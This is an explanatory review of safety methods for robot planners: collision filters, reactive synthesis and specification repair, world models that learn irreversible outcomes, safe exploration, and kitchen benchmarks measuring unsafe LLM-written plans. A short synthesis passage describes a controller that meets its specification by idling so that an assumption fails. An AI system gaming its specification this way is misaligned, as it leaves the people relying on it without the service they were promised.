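|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% → 68.0% | 59.3% → 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% → 76.5% | 60.0% → 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% → 71.3% | 57.5% → 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
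| Average | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

Collisions did not end a trial, but they often caused the task to fail. For example, the arm knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the object it was supposed to pick up. By preventing collisions, the filter also prevented such failures. In the long tasks, however, it lowered success by eight percentage points. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the model may then behave erratically. Long tasks might offer more opportunities for this, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because the filter raised success on the same tasks from 35.8% to 43.8% when the gripper could move but not rotate.

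Almost a third of the filtered runs included a collision, even though the filter comes with a proof that the gripper never hits the obstacle. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed it completely, and it doesn't cover the rest of the arm. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these kinds.

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) learns the rule itself from recordings of acceptable behaviour and expresses it in *signal temporal logic*, a relative of LTL for measured quantities such as speed. From recordings of robots that people steered along pavements, it derived 17 conditions that must always hold, including a clearance of at least 0.48 metres. A filter predicts the next five steps for each action the robot could take. If the chosen action would break the rule and someone is close, the filter switches to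 the action with the largest safety margin. It can also be set to give some weight to the original controller's preferences.

| Test | Collisions, without → with filter | Success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 14 → 4 | 32 → 30 routes completed |
| Walking among people, controller with memory | 38.1% → 18.5% of runs | 58.7% → 57.6% |
| Walking among people, controller without memory | 30.1% → 5.2% of runs | 32.1% → 32.7% |

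The changes in success in the last two rows are too small to be statistically significant. A collision ended the run in these tests, and the filter improved safety mostly by turning collisions into harmless failures, in which the robot neither collided nor arrived. The share of runs that ended this way rose from 3.2% to 23.9% for the controller with memory, and from 37.8% to 62.1% for the other.

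The car completed two fewer routes, but the benchmark's overall driving score, which also reflects infractions, rose from 62.96 to 65.61.

Nukapotula and colleagues found that the controller with memory lost task success for a reason similar to the one in the arm experiments. This controller remembers its recent actions, so when the filter replaces "forward" with "stop", the controller continues as if it had moved forward, and its later decisions get worse. When the filter always chose the safest action, task success fell by 4.3 points. Giving the controller's preferences a small weight, as in the table, reduced the loss to 1.1 points, because the filter then intervened only when the gain in safety was worthwhile.

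A filter can also leave the robot with no permitted action. In one of five simulated factory missions, a dense group of pedestrians left the robot with no acceptable new plan in time, and it had a collision. Runs with 50 pedestrians averaged about 2.5 collisions. Filters with a braking fallback avoid this problem if the obstacles stand still. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) reports no collisions with such a filter but gives no success rate, so the filter's effect on task success is unknown.

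### When an assumption about the surroundings fails

Instead of monitoring a planner, a designer can have a program construct the whole controller from written rules, which is known as *reactive synthesis*. The specification has the form

assumptions → guarantees.

The assumptions describe how the surroundings behave, and the guarantees how the robot must behave. The program either finds a controller that satisfies the formula whatever the surroundings do, or reports that the specification is *unrealizable*, meaning no such controller exists. This search can take impractically long for full LTL, so designers often use a restricted form called GR(1).

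The specification is an implication: if the assumptions about the surroundings hold, the controller must behave as required. Once the surroundings break an assumption, any behavior satisfies the specification. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system built on the assumption that fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When a 101st plane arrives, the controller may stop serving all of them and still be correct. A synthesis program might choose such a controller if it were simpler.

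A controller can also satisfy its specification by causing an assumption to fail. Suppose a robot must serve each order at the next step, and the designer assumes that orders keep coming and that the customer never repeats an order before receiving it. If the robot serves nothing, the customer never orders again, so the first assumption fails and the robot has met its specification. GR(1) synthesis prevents this by requiring the robot to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment satisfies the safety assumptions. But the robot can still avoid serving if it only has to serve each order "eventually", because no single step violates that guarantee.

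Bloem and colleagues argue that a good controller should help keep the assumptions about its surroundings true, and should still keep its guarantees as well as it can after one fails. They review several methods that achieve part of this. For example, a *k-resilient* controller keeps all its guarantees if safety assumptions fail at most k times between sufficiently long periods of normal behaviour.

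### Repairing the specification

If an assumption turns out to be false, the robot can replace it and compute a new controller. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) demonstrates this on a wheeled robot with an arm. The robot had to carry a cup between two tables after moving a block out of the way. Its specification assumed that a stone on another table would stay where it was. While the robot was reaching for the block, someone moved the stone to the place intended for the block.

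The robot stopped and relaxed the assumption just enough to allow the movement it had seen, which took 0.4 seconds. The specification was now unrealizable, because the robot had no skill for putting the block anywhere else. A repair program spent 16 seconds finding a new skill, which was to put the block where the stone had been. Synthesizing the new controller took another 1.1 seconds, and the robot carried on. If the program finds no useful skill, the robot stops and reports the problem.

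When an assumption fails, the method interrupts whatever skill the robot is executing. This is harmless if the robot is reaching for a block, but may not be if it is pouring hot oil. The revised assumption is also narrow, so the robot has to repeat the repair if the stone moves somewhere else.

Sometimes no new skill would help, and the designer has to give up part of a guarantee. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) study how to give up as little as possible. One of their examples is a pump in a coal mine, with two main guarantees:

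- G(high water → pump on)
- G(methane → pump off), because the pump could cause an explosion.

The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no controller can keep both guarantees. A simple repair deletes the false assumption and one of the guarantees. Deleting the methane guarantee produces a controller that runs the pump continuously, even when methane is present, while deleting the water guarantee produces one that never runs the pump.

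Weakening a rule preserves much more. The formula G(high water and no methane → pump on) still requires pumping in every case the designer originally had in mind, and the methane rule stays intact. The designer could instead weaken the methane rule and keep the water rule. Logic alone cannot establish whether a flood or an explosion is worse, so the designer should state in advance which guarantees the repair may weaken.

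Weakening a violated assumption can sometimes save every guarantee. In another example, a device shares a communication channel between two users. Each request must eventually succeed, but the device may not grant access while the channel is locked. The specification assumes that the channel is never locked, and this assumption is violated. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. Georgescu and colleagues instead assume that every lock eventually ends, which keeps all the guarantees.

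Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that preserved every original guarantee in all five case studies. But a guarantee can survive unchanged only if the new assumption still excludes the situations in which no controller could keep that guarantee. Seeing the channel locked once is no evidence that it will be unlocked again. If it stays locked, the new assumption fails too, and the controller is again free to do anything. Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis possible rather than because they are true.

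All these repairs begin after an assumption has failed, which is too late if the robot has already taken an irreversible action based on it. The robot therefore needs to check the facts behind such an action before taking it, as the lunar rover does.

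## Planning with learned predictions of irreversible outcomes

Most of the planners described so far start from something a person has written down, such as a list of actions and their effects or a limit on how hard other cars can brake. A robot that plans from camera images may have no such information. It can instead plan with a *world model*, a neural network trained on recordings to predict the results of actions. Tests for reverse plans need written preconditions and effects, so this robot has to learn from the recordings which outcomes are irreversible.

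*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast model of this kind. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. A predictor takes an embedding and an action and computes the embedding of the next image. To plan, the robot needs only a picture of the goal. The planner tries many action sequences in the model and looks for one whose last predicted embedding is as close as possible to the embedding of the goal picture. The robot carries out the first part of that sequence, then replans.

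*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows how this planner fails when an action may go irreversibly wrong. The paper's replacement, *Contingent Latent Planning* (CoLaP), keeps the world model and changes how the planner scores a plan.

### How an average hides a fall

In their main example, a patch of ice lies between a robot and its goal. The direct route takes 10 steps, but halfway across the robot falls through with probability 0.5 and is stuck until the run ends at step 50. A detour around the ice takes 20 steps. If a run that never arrives counts as 50 steps, the expected times are:

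- across the ice: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps
- around the ice: 20 steps

The detour is better, but the original planner tends to cross. Its predictor learned by minimizing squared error, which pushes it to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If "fallen" is 0, "across" is 1, and each is equally likely, always predicting 1 gives a mean squared error of 0.5, while always predicting 0.5 gives only 0.25. Training therefore favours a state halfway between crossing and falling, which never occurs. When Chowdhury and colleagues applied a simple classifier to predictions made just before real falls, it labelled them "not fallen".

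FF-Replan also planned for a single future, but at least that future was a possible one.

More computation cannot make up for predicting only the average outcome, which Chowdhury and colleagues prove by comparing two worlds. In one, the first step onto the ice leads either to a fall or to safety. In the other, it always leads to the in-between state, and the robot then reaches the goal safely in 10 steps. The average prediction is the same in both worlds, so a planner that uses only averages must act the same way in both. Crossing loses 10 steps on average in the first world, and taking the detour loses 10 steps in the second. In an experiment on four tasks, they gave a planner with one predicted future 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans, to match CoLaP's computing time. Its success rate rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, while CoLaP reached 81.4%.

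### Why a symmetric distance undercharges a fall

The original planner's score is also flawed because it rewards being close to the goal even when the robot can no longer get there. A robot that has fallen through the ice five steps from the goal scores better than one on the detour with 15 steps to go, but only the second robot will arrive.

One remedy is to estimate the time to the goal instead of the distance. *Time-to-Goal* (Yu, 2026) did this with the same kind of world model and raised the average success rate on four benchmarks from 32.7% to 63.0%. But if the time estimate is symmetric, giving the same time from x to y as from y to x, it also understates how serious a fall is.

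Let d(x, y) be the estimated number of steps from x to y. Let z be the state of the robot on the ice, z′ its state just after falling, and g the goal.

1. Falling takes one step, so d(z, z′) ≤ 1.
2. If d is symmetric, then d(z′, z) ≤ 1, as if the robot could climb out as quickly as it fell in.
3. By the triangle inequality, going to the goal directly never takes longer than going via z. So d(z′, g) ≤ d(z′, z) + d(z, g) ≤ 1 + d(z, g).

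A fall therefore adds at most one step to the estimated time remaining. If the robot falls halfway across, with five steps to go, the new estimate is at most six. The robot has used six steps by then, so the planner counts this outcome as at most 12 steps instead of 50. It would estimate the crossing at no more than 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 11 steps and choose it over the detour, even though its predictions include the fall.

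### Learning from runs in which nobody returns

CoLaP uses a *quasimetric*, a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but may differ between the way there and the way back. The training method comes from Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*. It adjusts d to satisfy two demands:

- Between randomly chosen images, d should be as large as possible, up to a cap of 50 steps.
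- From each image to the next one in the same run, d should be at most 1.

The second demand applies only forwards in time. If the recordings contain a path of k steps from x to y, the triangle inequality keeps d(x, y) at or below k. Without such a path, nothing keeps the estimate low, so it rises to the cap. Some recorded robots fall through the ice, so the step into the water counts as at most 1. None climbs out, so the estimated time from the water to the goal rises to 50, the length of a whole run, without anyone having to label the falls as failures.

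This estimate doesn't penalize a useful irreversible step, such as cracking an egg for an omelette, as long as the recordings show omelettes being made from cracked eggs.

But the estimate reflects only what happened in the data. If no robot in the data ever picked a cup up from the floor, dropping a cup would appear irreversible. The planner also can't learn about a hazard that no robot triggered. Chowdhury and colleagues' recordings contain plenty of failures. In one task, the robot arm broke in 21.6% of the recorded runs, which did no real damage because the runs were simulated.

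Minimizing expected time also protects the robot only weakly. If p is the chance of falling, crossing takes 10 + 40p steps on average, which is less than 20 whenever p is below 25%. The planner would therefore accept a 24% chance of losing the robot to save ten steps. If the time limit and the cap were both raised to 100 steps, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 11%. The time limit determines how much risk the robot takes, so a designer who wants a stricter limit on risk has to add a safety constraint.

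### Sampling futures

To replace the average with distinct outcomes, CoLaP adds a small network, the *sampler*, which turns each prediction into a random draw from the possible next embeddings. Its training score, where lower is better, is the average distance between the samples and the real outcome, minus half the average distance between two samples. In the ice example, always predicting 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, while predicting 0 half the time and 1 half the time scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Training therefore favors a sampler that keeps the two outcomes apart.

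The sampler learns from 5,000 runs that the world model never trained on, because the model may have memorized how its own training runs ended. That would make the outcomes look less uncertain than they are. Moments just before a possible accident are rare, so the researchers used the simulator's record of positions to find them and made them half of the training examples. On a real robot, designers would need another way to find these moments.

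For each candidate plan, CoLaP draws eight futures and averages their times to the goal. At one recorded moment on the ice, two of the eight futures contained a fall, close to the real rate of 29%. Eight samples are enough for hazards this common, since a typical crossing in the tests failed half the time. But an outcome with a probability of 5% would be absent from all eight about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 66%).

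### Looking first

The original planner also commits to one sequence of actions, so it cannot account for the benefit of gaining information. Suppose two doors lead to the goal, each in 10 steps, and one is locked at random. Trying the wrong door adds 8 steps, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, for a total of 12. A planner that fixes every action in advance cannot use what the switch shows, so the visit only adds 2 steps.

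CoLaP gives each candidate plan an alternative ending. After one or two steps, it divides the eight futures into two groups according to what the robot would observe, and assigns each group whichever of the two endings works better for it. Futures that the robot could not tell apart when choosing an ending go into the same group. The robot then carries out the first two steps and replans.

In a test that replaced the world model with a perfect simulator, branching raised success on the locked-door task from 59% to 87%. The robot visited the switch in 73.5% of runs with branching and in none without it. Branching helps only if the robot learns something useful before the irreversible outcome. The ice gives no warning, so the robot had nothing to branch on there, and it succeeded every time with or without branching.

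### Results on nine tasks

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, with 200 runs of each. The table compares CoLaP with the original planner and with GCIVL, which learns a policy directly from the recordings and doesn't plan.

| Task | What can go wrong | Original planner | GCIVL | CoLaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | Robot falls through | 75.0% | 67.0% | 99.5% |
| Two doors, one with a cracked floor | Robot falls through | 39.0% | 73.5% | 83.5% |
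| Random pushes | Nothing irreversible | 93.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Locked door | Nothing irreversible | 0.0% | 0.0% | 71.0% |
| Arm near a thin hazard | Arm breaks | 60.5% | 78.0% | 92.0% |
| Arm near a wide hazard | Arm breaks | 57.0% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Pushing a block past a pit | Block falls in | 37.5% | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| Pushing a block near a pit | Pusher falls in | 46.0% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
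| Carrying a cube over a hole | Cube falls in | 0.0% | 32.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | | 45.4% | 56.9% | 66.8% |

More than a third of the gap between the two planners' averages comes from the locked-door task, where nothing is irreversible. The effect of irreversible outcomes is clearer in the first two tasks and the two with the arm. With the hazard switched off, a planner with one predicted future succeeded in at least 99.5% of runs on each of these tasks, so the hazard caused nearly all its failures. The next table shows average success on these four tasks, without branching.

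| | Distance to the goal picture | Asymmetric time-to-goal |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 55.4% | 67.9% |
| Eight sampled futures | 61.9% | 88.9% |

Sampling adds 21 points when the planner scores futures by asymmetric time-to-goal, but only 6.5 when it scores them by distance, because a sampled fall is still scored as close to the goal. A symmetric time-to-goal with the same eight futures reached 61.1%, no better than plain distance, as expected from the derivation above. With 32 futures, the asymmetric version averaged 80.0% and the symmetric one 59.2%, though the symmetric one scored slightly higher on the task with the cracked floor.

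### The pit

On the first pit task, the original planner, which ignored the risk, reached the goal almost three times as often as CoLaP. Chowdhury and colleagues explain that the safe route first takes the pusher away from its position in the goal picture. CoLaP plans only five steps ahead, so it rarely completes that route, and avoiding the pit does not help it reach the goal. The original planner pushes the block straight across and sometimes reaches the goal.

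CoLaP's way of planning seems to suit this task badly for other reasons too. Even with the pit switched off, a planner with the new time-to-goal and one predicted future succeeded in only 19.5% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the original planner with the pit in place.

In the cube task, the world model causes the failure. The arm fills most of the image, and the embedding barely changes when the cube moves. The planner therefore drops the cube and matches the arm's position in the goal image.

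### Models that predict success for failing actions

Larger robot world models can also predict success for actions that fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested released models on actions that had failed when a robot or simulator carried them out. In one group of simulated tasks, a model trained further on its official data still rated about 80% of these failures as successes. One likely reason is that the training recordings usually show only one action in each situation, so the model can predict the outcome without learning how a different action would change it.

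To remedy this, Xu and colleagues take successful recordings and alter the actions from some point on, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. They run the altered version to see whether it fails, then train the model on the results. In the same group of tasks, this reduced the share of failures rated as successes to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. On a real arm, the share fell from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30 for one model trained this way and 12 of 30 for another.

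A model can also avoid rating failures as successes by predicting failure for nearly everything. In another group of tasks, the repaired model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures. Even in the first group, this false-alarm rate rose from 31% to 38%. A planner that relied on such a model would reject many actions that work.

The remedy requires someone to carry out the failing actions. This is cheap for a dropped plastic cup, but not for a broken arm.

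### Earlier ways to learn what can be undone

Researchers were looking for ways to learn without getting stuck long before these world models existed. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) let a robot explore only if it could still return home with a chosen probability. Determining whether a policy that meets this requirement exists is NP-hard, so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

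They also showed that an average model is not enough to judge safety. Suppose a door on the way home is either always open or permanently locked, with equal probability. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps trying seems certain to get home. In reality, the robot has a 50% chance of being locked out for good.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause allowed a simulated rover to visit a place only if the place was safe and the rover could reach it and return safely. The rover inferred safety from nearby measurements. If a spot is well within the safe range and conditions change only gradually, its surroundings must be safe too. The method needs a safe starting area and a known limit on how abruptly conditions can change.

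*Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) dropped these requirements and accepted some accidents. The robot learns one policy for its task and another for returning to the start. Before each action, the robot estimates its chance of getting back, and the return policy takes over if the estimate is too low. In a small grid world, raising the minimum estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of times a person would have had to rescue the robot by 78%. A simulated robot near a cliff needed about a tenth as many rescues as it did with ordinary training. Early in training, however, the estimate may be wrong, so the robot can still fall off the cliff.

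*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) estimates reversibility from the order of events. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with a glass and a rubber ball that fall off a table. The glass is always on the table first and on the floor later, whereas the ball bounces, so its two positions occur in either order. A network trained to put shuffled events in order will therefore predict the order with high confidence for the glass and low confidence for the ball. The robot treats a step as irreversible when the network's confidence exceeds a threshold.

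The robot can then either avoid such steps entirely or accept a penalty for taking them. The choice matters in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes but cannot pull them. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels require at least one irreversible push, so a ban would make those levels unsolvable. An agent with a penalty got stuck less often than one without it and solved nearly all the levels.

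The network compares only events that are close together in time, so it may misjudge a step that takes a long time to undo. *Learning to Undo* describes a method for extending this time range without retraining.

### Two identical buttons

All these methods rely on recordings, assumptions or a tolerance for accidents. A robot that learns only by trial needs at least one of these. Suppose it must press one of two buttons that look the same, where one opens the door to the goal and the other destroys the robot. If it presses the left button with probability q, it survives with probability 1 − q when the left button is fatal, and with probability q when the right one is. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the robot's chance of survival is no higher than 50%. Better learning can't improve this, because the robot has nothing to learn from until it has pressed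 a button.

In a series of ten such rooms, where the earlier rooms reveal nothing about the later ones, no robot can guarantee a survival chance above 1 in 1,024. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Some guarantees for learning algorithms avoid the problem of irreversible actions by comparing the robot only with the best it could do from its present state. By that measure, a robot that has taken a fatal action performs perfectly, because all its later actions are equally useless. Stronger guarantees can lead to worse outcomes. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, in sufficiently difficult environments, an agent certain to become optimal in the long run must keep trying everything, and therefore ends up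 destroyed or unable to do some things it could do before.

Prior knowledge can help a robot avoid some fatal actions without trying them. CoLaP uses recordings of other robots taking such actions, and Turchetta and colleagues' rover relies on neighbouring places being similar. A robot can also ask someone who knows which actions are safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or accept near-certain catastrophe. If the helper's behaviour is simple enough to learn and similar situations call for similar actions, the learner can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the helper's.

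If waiting is safe, a robot without knowledge or help can survive by pressing neither button, but then it will never reach a goal behind the door.

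## Cooking tasks and damage that no rule detects

A planner that learns from camera images can recognize damage only if the damage is visible. It can see that a robot has fallen through ice, but a cutting board that has held raw chicken may look exactly like a clean one. If the robot then slices lettuce on that board, every action succeeds, and the first sign of trouble may be somebody falling ill a day later.

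### Why kitchens make guarantees difficult

Many cooking steps are irreversible. Heat sets an egg permanently, and a chopped carrot stays chopped. A cook can't remove salt from a soup, but can dilute it with more water and vegetables. Ingredients also run out. A robot that burns one of six onions loses a few minutes, but if it burns the last one, it can no longer finish a recipe that needs onions.

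Some cooking mistakes produce visible signs. *Real-Time Cooked Food Image Synthesis and Visual Cooking Progress Monitoring* (2025) describes a camera system for ovens, based on recordings of 1,708 cooking sessions, that tracks changes in the food's colour and texture. A robot with such a monitor could take the food out before it burns. But bacteria don't change the colour of lettuce, and a cake mixture without baking powder looks normal until it fails to rise, so neither problem would prompt the robot to replan in time.

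### SIMMER's symbolic kitchen

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a test for mistakes that give no signal. A language model receives a cooking task and a description of a kitchen, and writes a complete plan. A program, the *executor*, then runs the plan in a symbolic kitchen, which is a list of facts about each object, without images or movements. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which combine in about 46,800 plausible ways. The researchers took the actions and objects from recipes on the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables. GPT-5.4 drafted the definitions, and the researchers corrected them.

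Each action has preconditions, such as empty hands for grabbing an object, and effects. The executor works in two phases:

1. While the plan runs, it checks the preconditions of each action, records any that are false and updates the facts. The updates include contamination: raw meat and unwashed vegetables contaminate any surface they touch, and the surface contaminates the next food.
2. After the last action, it inspects the kitchen for food that is still contaminated, raw or unwashed, and for appliances that are still on.

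An *immediate failure* occurs when an action's precondition is false, which a robot would notice at once because the action wouldn't work. Lu and colleagues take the term *latent failure* from safety engineering and use it for a failure that breaks no precondition and comes to light only later. They call a latent failure *irreversible* if no later action can repair it. Forgetting to salt a soup is a latent failure, but the robot can still add the salt before serving.

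According to the published pseudocode, when an action's precondition is false, the executor records the failure, applies the action's effects anyway, and continues. A single plan can therefore collect many failures, including some that a real robot would never reach because it would already have stopped.

### The cutting board, step by step

In the paper's main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then makes a salad on the same board without washing it. The table shows a version of this plan.

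| Step | Change that the robot doesn't see | What could still save the salad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slice the raw chicken | The board becomes contaminated | Washing the board |
| 2. Cook the chicken | The chicken becomes safe, but the board doesn't | Washing the board |
| 3. Slice the vegetables on the board | The vegetables become contaminated | Washing the board and slicing fresh vegetables |
| 4. Mix the salad | The contamination spreads through the bowl | Making a new salad in a clean bowl |
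| 5. Serve | People eat the contaminated salad | Nothing |

The commitment point comes just before the vegetables touch the board in step 3. Until then, the robot can remove the danger by washing up. A replanner could intervene after any of the first four steps, but nothing would trigger it, because every observation, including the sliced vegetables, matches what the plan predicted.

Whether the contamination of the vegetables is irreversible, as Lu and colleagues call it, depends on the goal and the supplies. Their executor counts contaminated food as a failure only if the robot serves it without cooking it, so the same vegetables could safely go into a stew. If the goal is a salad and there are no more vegetables, the robot is in a dead end after step 3, but nobody has eaten anything yet, and the harm comes only if the robot carries on with the plan.

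### Six language models and 100 recipes

In March 2026, Lu and colleagues gave six language models 100 cooking tasks, which involved about 27 actions on average. The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans contained each kind of failure.

| Model | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
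| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 34 |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the most error-free plans, 17 out of 100. Most immediate failures were mundane, such as grabbing an egg while already holding a bowl, and a robot could often recover from them by replanning. Nothing would prompt it to replan after the irreversible failures, which appeared in 20% to 45% of plans.

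Latent failures most often occurred because models did not track how contamination spreads. They also skipped steps that recipes don't state, and left the oven on or the fridge open once the food was ready. A benchmark's safety rules can themselves be disputable. For example, one of the unstated steps that SIMMER requires is washing dirty eggshells before cracking them, but the US Department of Agriculture advises consumers not to wash shop-bought eggs because washing can increase the risk of contamination.

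These figures show how often the models planned an unsafe sequence of actions in a kitchen represented only as a list of facts. In a real kitchen, a robot could also drop the chicken, and the board might carry too few bacteria to make anyone ill. Newer versions of several of these models have since appeared, and a later benchmark, described below, tested some of them on related tasks.

### Feedback, foresight and a list of hazards

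Lu and colleagues also tried several ways of improving GPT-5.4's plans. The table gives the average number of failures per plan.

| Method | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan written in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| ReAct: act, observe, choose the next action | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
| Foresight, state tracking only | 0.69 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Foresight, safety checks only | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
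| Foresight, both parts | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

With ReAct, the model received an update from the executor after every action. This almost eliminated immediate failures, as one would expect from a robot that replans, but latent failures rose by more than three quarters. According to Lu and colleagues, the updates contained no warning about latent failures, and the model's extra corrective actions created more opportunities for contamination.

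The paper's own method, *counterfactual foresight*, works without feedback. It prompts the model to imagine the consequences of each action before writing it down, and to revise the action if it finds a problem. In one breakfast task, GPT-5.4 originally handled raw bacon and then touched the bread with unwashed hands. With foresight, it handled the bread and cheese first, which made the order safe.

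Imagining consequences did not reduce latent failures when the model only had to keep track of the state. Latent failures halved when the prompt included the safety checks, which name particular hazards, such as using one cutting board for raw meat and vegetables without cleaning it. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a person telling the model which dangers to look for.

The paper's largest reported reduction in irreversible failures was for Claude Opus 4.6, whose average fell 75%, from 1.03 to 0.26 per plan. The share of Claude's plans with at least one irreversible failure fell less, from 28% to 16%. This share rose slightly for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 21%, and for Qwen 3.5 27B, from 34% to 37%. Claude did equally well on both measures with a simpler method, drafting a plan and then reviewing it against a checklist that also mentioned raw meat and unwashed hands.

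The model settings also favoured foresight. GPT-5.4 ran with low reasoning effort for ordinary plans and high effort for foresight, and Claude had extended thinking switched on only for foresight, so some of the gains may come from more reasoning.

### The constraint that nobody wrote

Suppose the salad robot has three safety constraints: keep the blade away from hands, never heat an empty pan, and never hit anything. Even with a correct proof that it satisfies all three at every moment, the robot can still serve a harmful meal, because none of them prohibits letting raw chicken contaminate food that won't be cooked.

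Adding the missing constraint may not be enough, because the model may not include the fact that the constraint depends on. If the model records where the board is but not whether it is contaminated, a clean board and a contaminated one are the same state. A rule about that state must either forbid slicing vegetables on both boards, which prevents the robot from ever making a salad, or allow it on both. A designer can solve this by adding contamination to the model, or by writing a rule about the robot's past actions and having the monitor record them.

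Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. *SafeMind* (2025) tests language models on household tasks with three kinds of constraint:

- A *factual* constraint must hold at every step.
- A *causal* constraint requires one action to come before another. The robot must release the pressure in a pressure cooker before opening it, for example.
- A *temporal* constraint requires an action within a certain window, such as pouring oil into the pan no more than two steps after turning on the stove.

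The causal constraint "wash the cutting board before slicing the vegetables" allows contamination, because a robot can obey it by washing the board, slicing the chicken and then slicing the vegetables. The constraint "slice the vegetables before the chicken" prevents contamination, but it also rules out the harmless plan of slicing the chicken, washing the board and then slicing the vegetables.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, use a rule that handles both cases: after contact with something contaminated, avoid clean objects until the contaminated surface has been sanitized. For the board, one could write this in linear temporal logic as

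G(chicken on board → (¬vegetables on board U board washed)).

The researchers used rules of this kind to monitor simulated robot arms. But the tasks already contained the contamination, so the violations are weak evidence of how well the robots would avoid causing it.

Another option is to make the condition a precondition of the action. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, slicing food requires a clean knife. If SIMMER's kitchen similarly required a clean board, the executor would report an immediate failure at step 3, and a replanner would wash the board. Whether a failure is latent therefore depends partly on which preconditions people have written. The lunar rover's method would block the slicing until the robot knew the board was clean, but it would also need this precondition.

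SIMMER's own checks are also incomplete. The pseudocode checks the finished meal for contamination, raw food and dirt, and checks for appliances left on. These checks would miss the paper's example of a cake without baking powder, or a dish containing nuts for someone with an allergy.

Guarantees about collisions have a similar limit. Engineers have tested a filter, like the one described earlier for robot arms, on a full-scale arm in a real cooking environment. When the surroundings change, the filter adjusts movements that engineers have already validated, which is faster and more robust than planning them again. If the model of the arm and its surroundings is accurate, the filter guarantees that the arm avoids collisions, but the arm could still carry lettuce to a contaminated board.

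### Keeping a record of every contact

A robot that can't see contamination can sometimes infer it from what has touched what. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) tests this ability with 624 household tasks that the robot has already begun. The planner receives the hygiene rules and a complete record of past contacts, and must finish the task safely or recognize that it can't.

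In one task, the robot's left gripper touches a contaminated tray and then the handle of a spoon. If the robot washes both grippers but not the spoon, it contaminates a gripper again when it next picks up the spoon. A robot could try to avoid such problems by cleaning everything after every contact, but it might run out of time or supplies.

The table shows how often each planner gave a correct response.

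| Planner | All tasks | Food preparation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 46.6% | 38.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| Hygiene-NSP | 94.4% | 100.0% |

These scores are much higher than the share of error-free plans in SIMMER, but the tests are too different to show how much the models have improved. Every planner here received the hygiene rules, which SIMMER's ordinary prompt left out.

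Even with the rules, the language models made mistakes that a check of the finished task would miss. In a leftover-storage task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash put everything in the right place, but one gripper had picked up peanut residue from a shared handle and then grasped a food container that had to stay peanut-free.

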